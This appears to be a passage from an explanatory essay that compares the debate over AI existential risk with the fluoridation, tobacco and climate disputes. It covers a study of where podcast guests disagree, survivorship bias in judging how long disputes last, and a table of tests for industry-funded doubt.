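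Of the 9,182 pairs compared on existential risk, 82% had contradictory conclusions. Causal claims made up 40% of the basic disagreements, forecasts 26%, and value judgements only 11%. Current facts made up 19%, half the share expected from how often the guests mentioned facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

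In Martin's interviews, by contrast, two of the four points of disagreement were what is right and who should decide. If Koçak and colleagues are correct, research should be able to do more to resolve the AI dispute than it has done to resolve the one over fluoride.

Koçak and colleagues studied guests on only one podcast and used language models to do the sorting, and speakers may not reveal what motivates them. They also did not follow anyone over time, so they can say which disagreements evidence could address but not whether anybody would change their mind. They cite an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months discussing AI risk and ended with little convergence. That result is closer to what Martin would predict.

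### The trouble with arguing from one case

People remember the fluoridation dispute because it lasted. Many disputes over health and technology end within a few years, and few people write books about those. Suppose that one new dispute in ten lasts 50 years and the other nine last two years each. Among disputes still going on at any given moment, the long ones would be about three-quarters:

(1 × 50) ÷ (1 × 50 + 9 × 2) ≈ 74%

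Nine out of ten disputes end quickly, but someone who studied only live ones would conclude that they nearly always drag on. Martin compares fluoridation with nuclear power, pesticides, genetically modified crops, microwaves and vaccination, which have all been subjects of lasting disputes. His prediction that such controversies won't end soon is a good one for a dispute that is already 75 years old, but much less reliable for one that reached most of the public only a few years ago.

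Tobacco and climate change are rival precedents that suggest different outcomes. Cigarette companies paid for research and publicity that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. A 1969 internal memo at one of them, Brown & Williamson, described doubt as the company's product. The evidence eventually settled the dispute, and no serious scientist now disputes that smoking causes lung cancer, but it took decades. Fossil fuel companies also paid to cast doubt on climate change. Scientists agreed on its main cause long ago, but politicians kept fighting over it. So scientists can settle a question with or without the political dispute ending.

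Several observations could help to distinguish the two kinds of dispute:

| What to look for | If AI resembles fluoridation | If AI resembles tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the doubters | Mostly nobody with a stake in the outcome | Companies that profit from delay |
| What company staff say in private | Much the same as in public | They accept dangers the company publicly doubts |
| What happens when the money stops | Dissent continues | Dissent shrinks |
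| What stronger evidence does | Campaigners turn to another objection | Independent scientists converge |

The evidence so far is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan had no AI model to sell when they wrote their 2025 essay, and they revised part of their view when the evidence changed, so they do not resemble paid doubters. The employees who spoke to Axios, however, were more worried than their companies' public reassurances suggested. But the heads of those companies have also warned publicly about the danger, which tobacco executives did not do about cigarettes. Money could corrupt warnings as well as reassurances, so anyone using the tobacco test has to apply it to both.

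Private documents are the most useful of these tests, because a company can sincerely believe a convenient claim, and only its internal records can show whether it did. Lawyers obtained the tobacco companies' papers only after decades of lawsuits. The METR staff who now work inside Anthropic could notice within months a gap between what the company knows and what it publishes, if they can see the relevant records and are free to report it.
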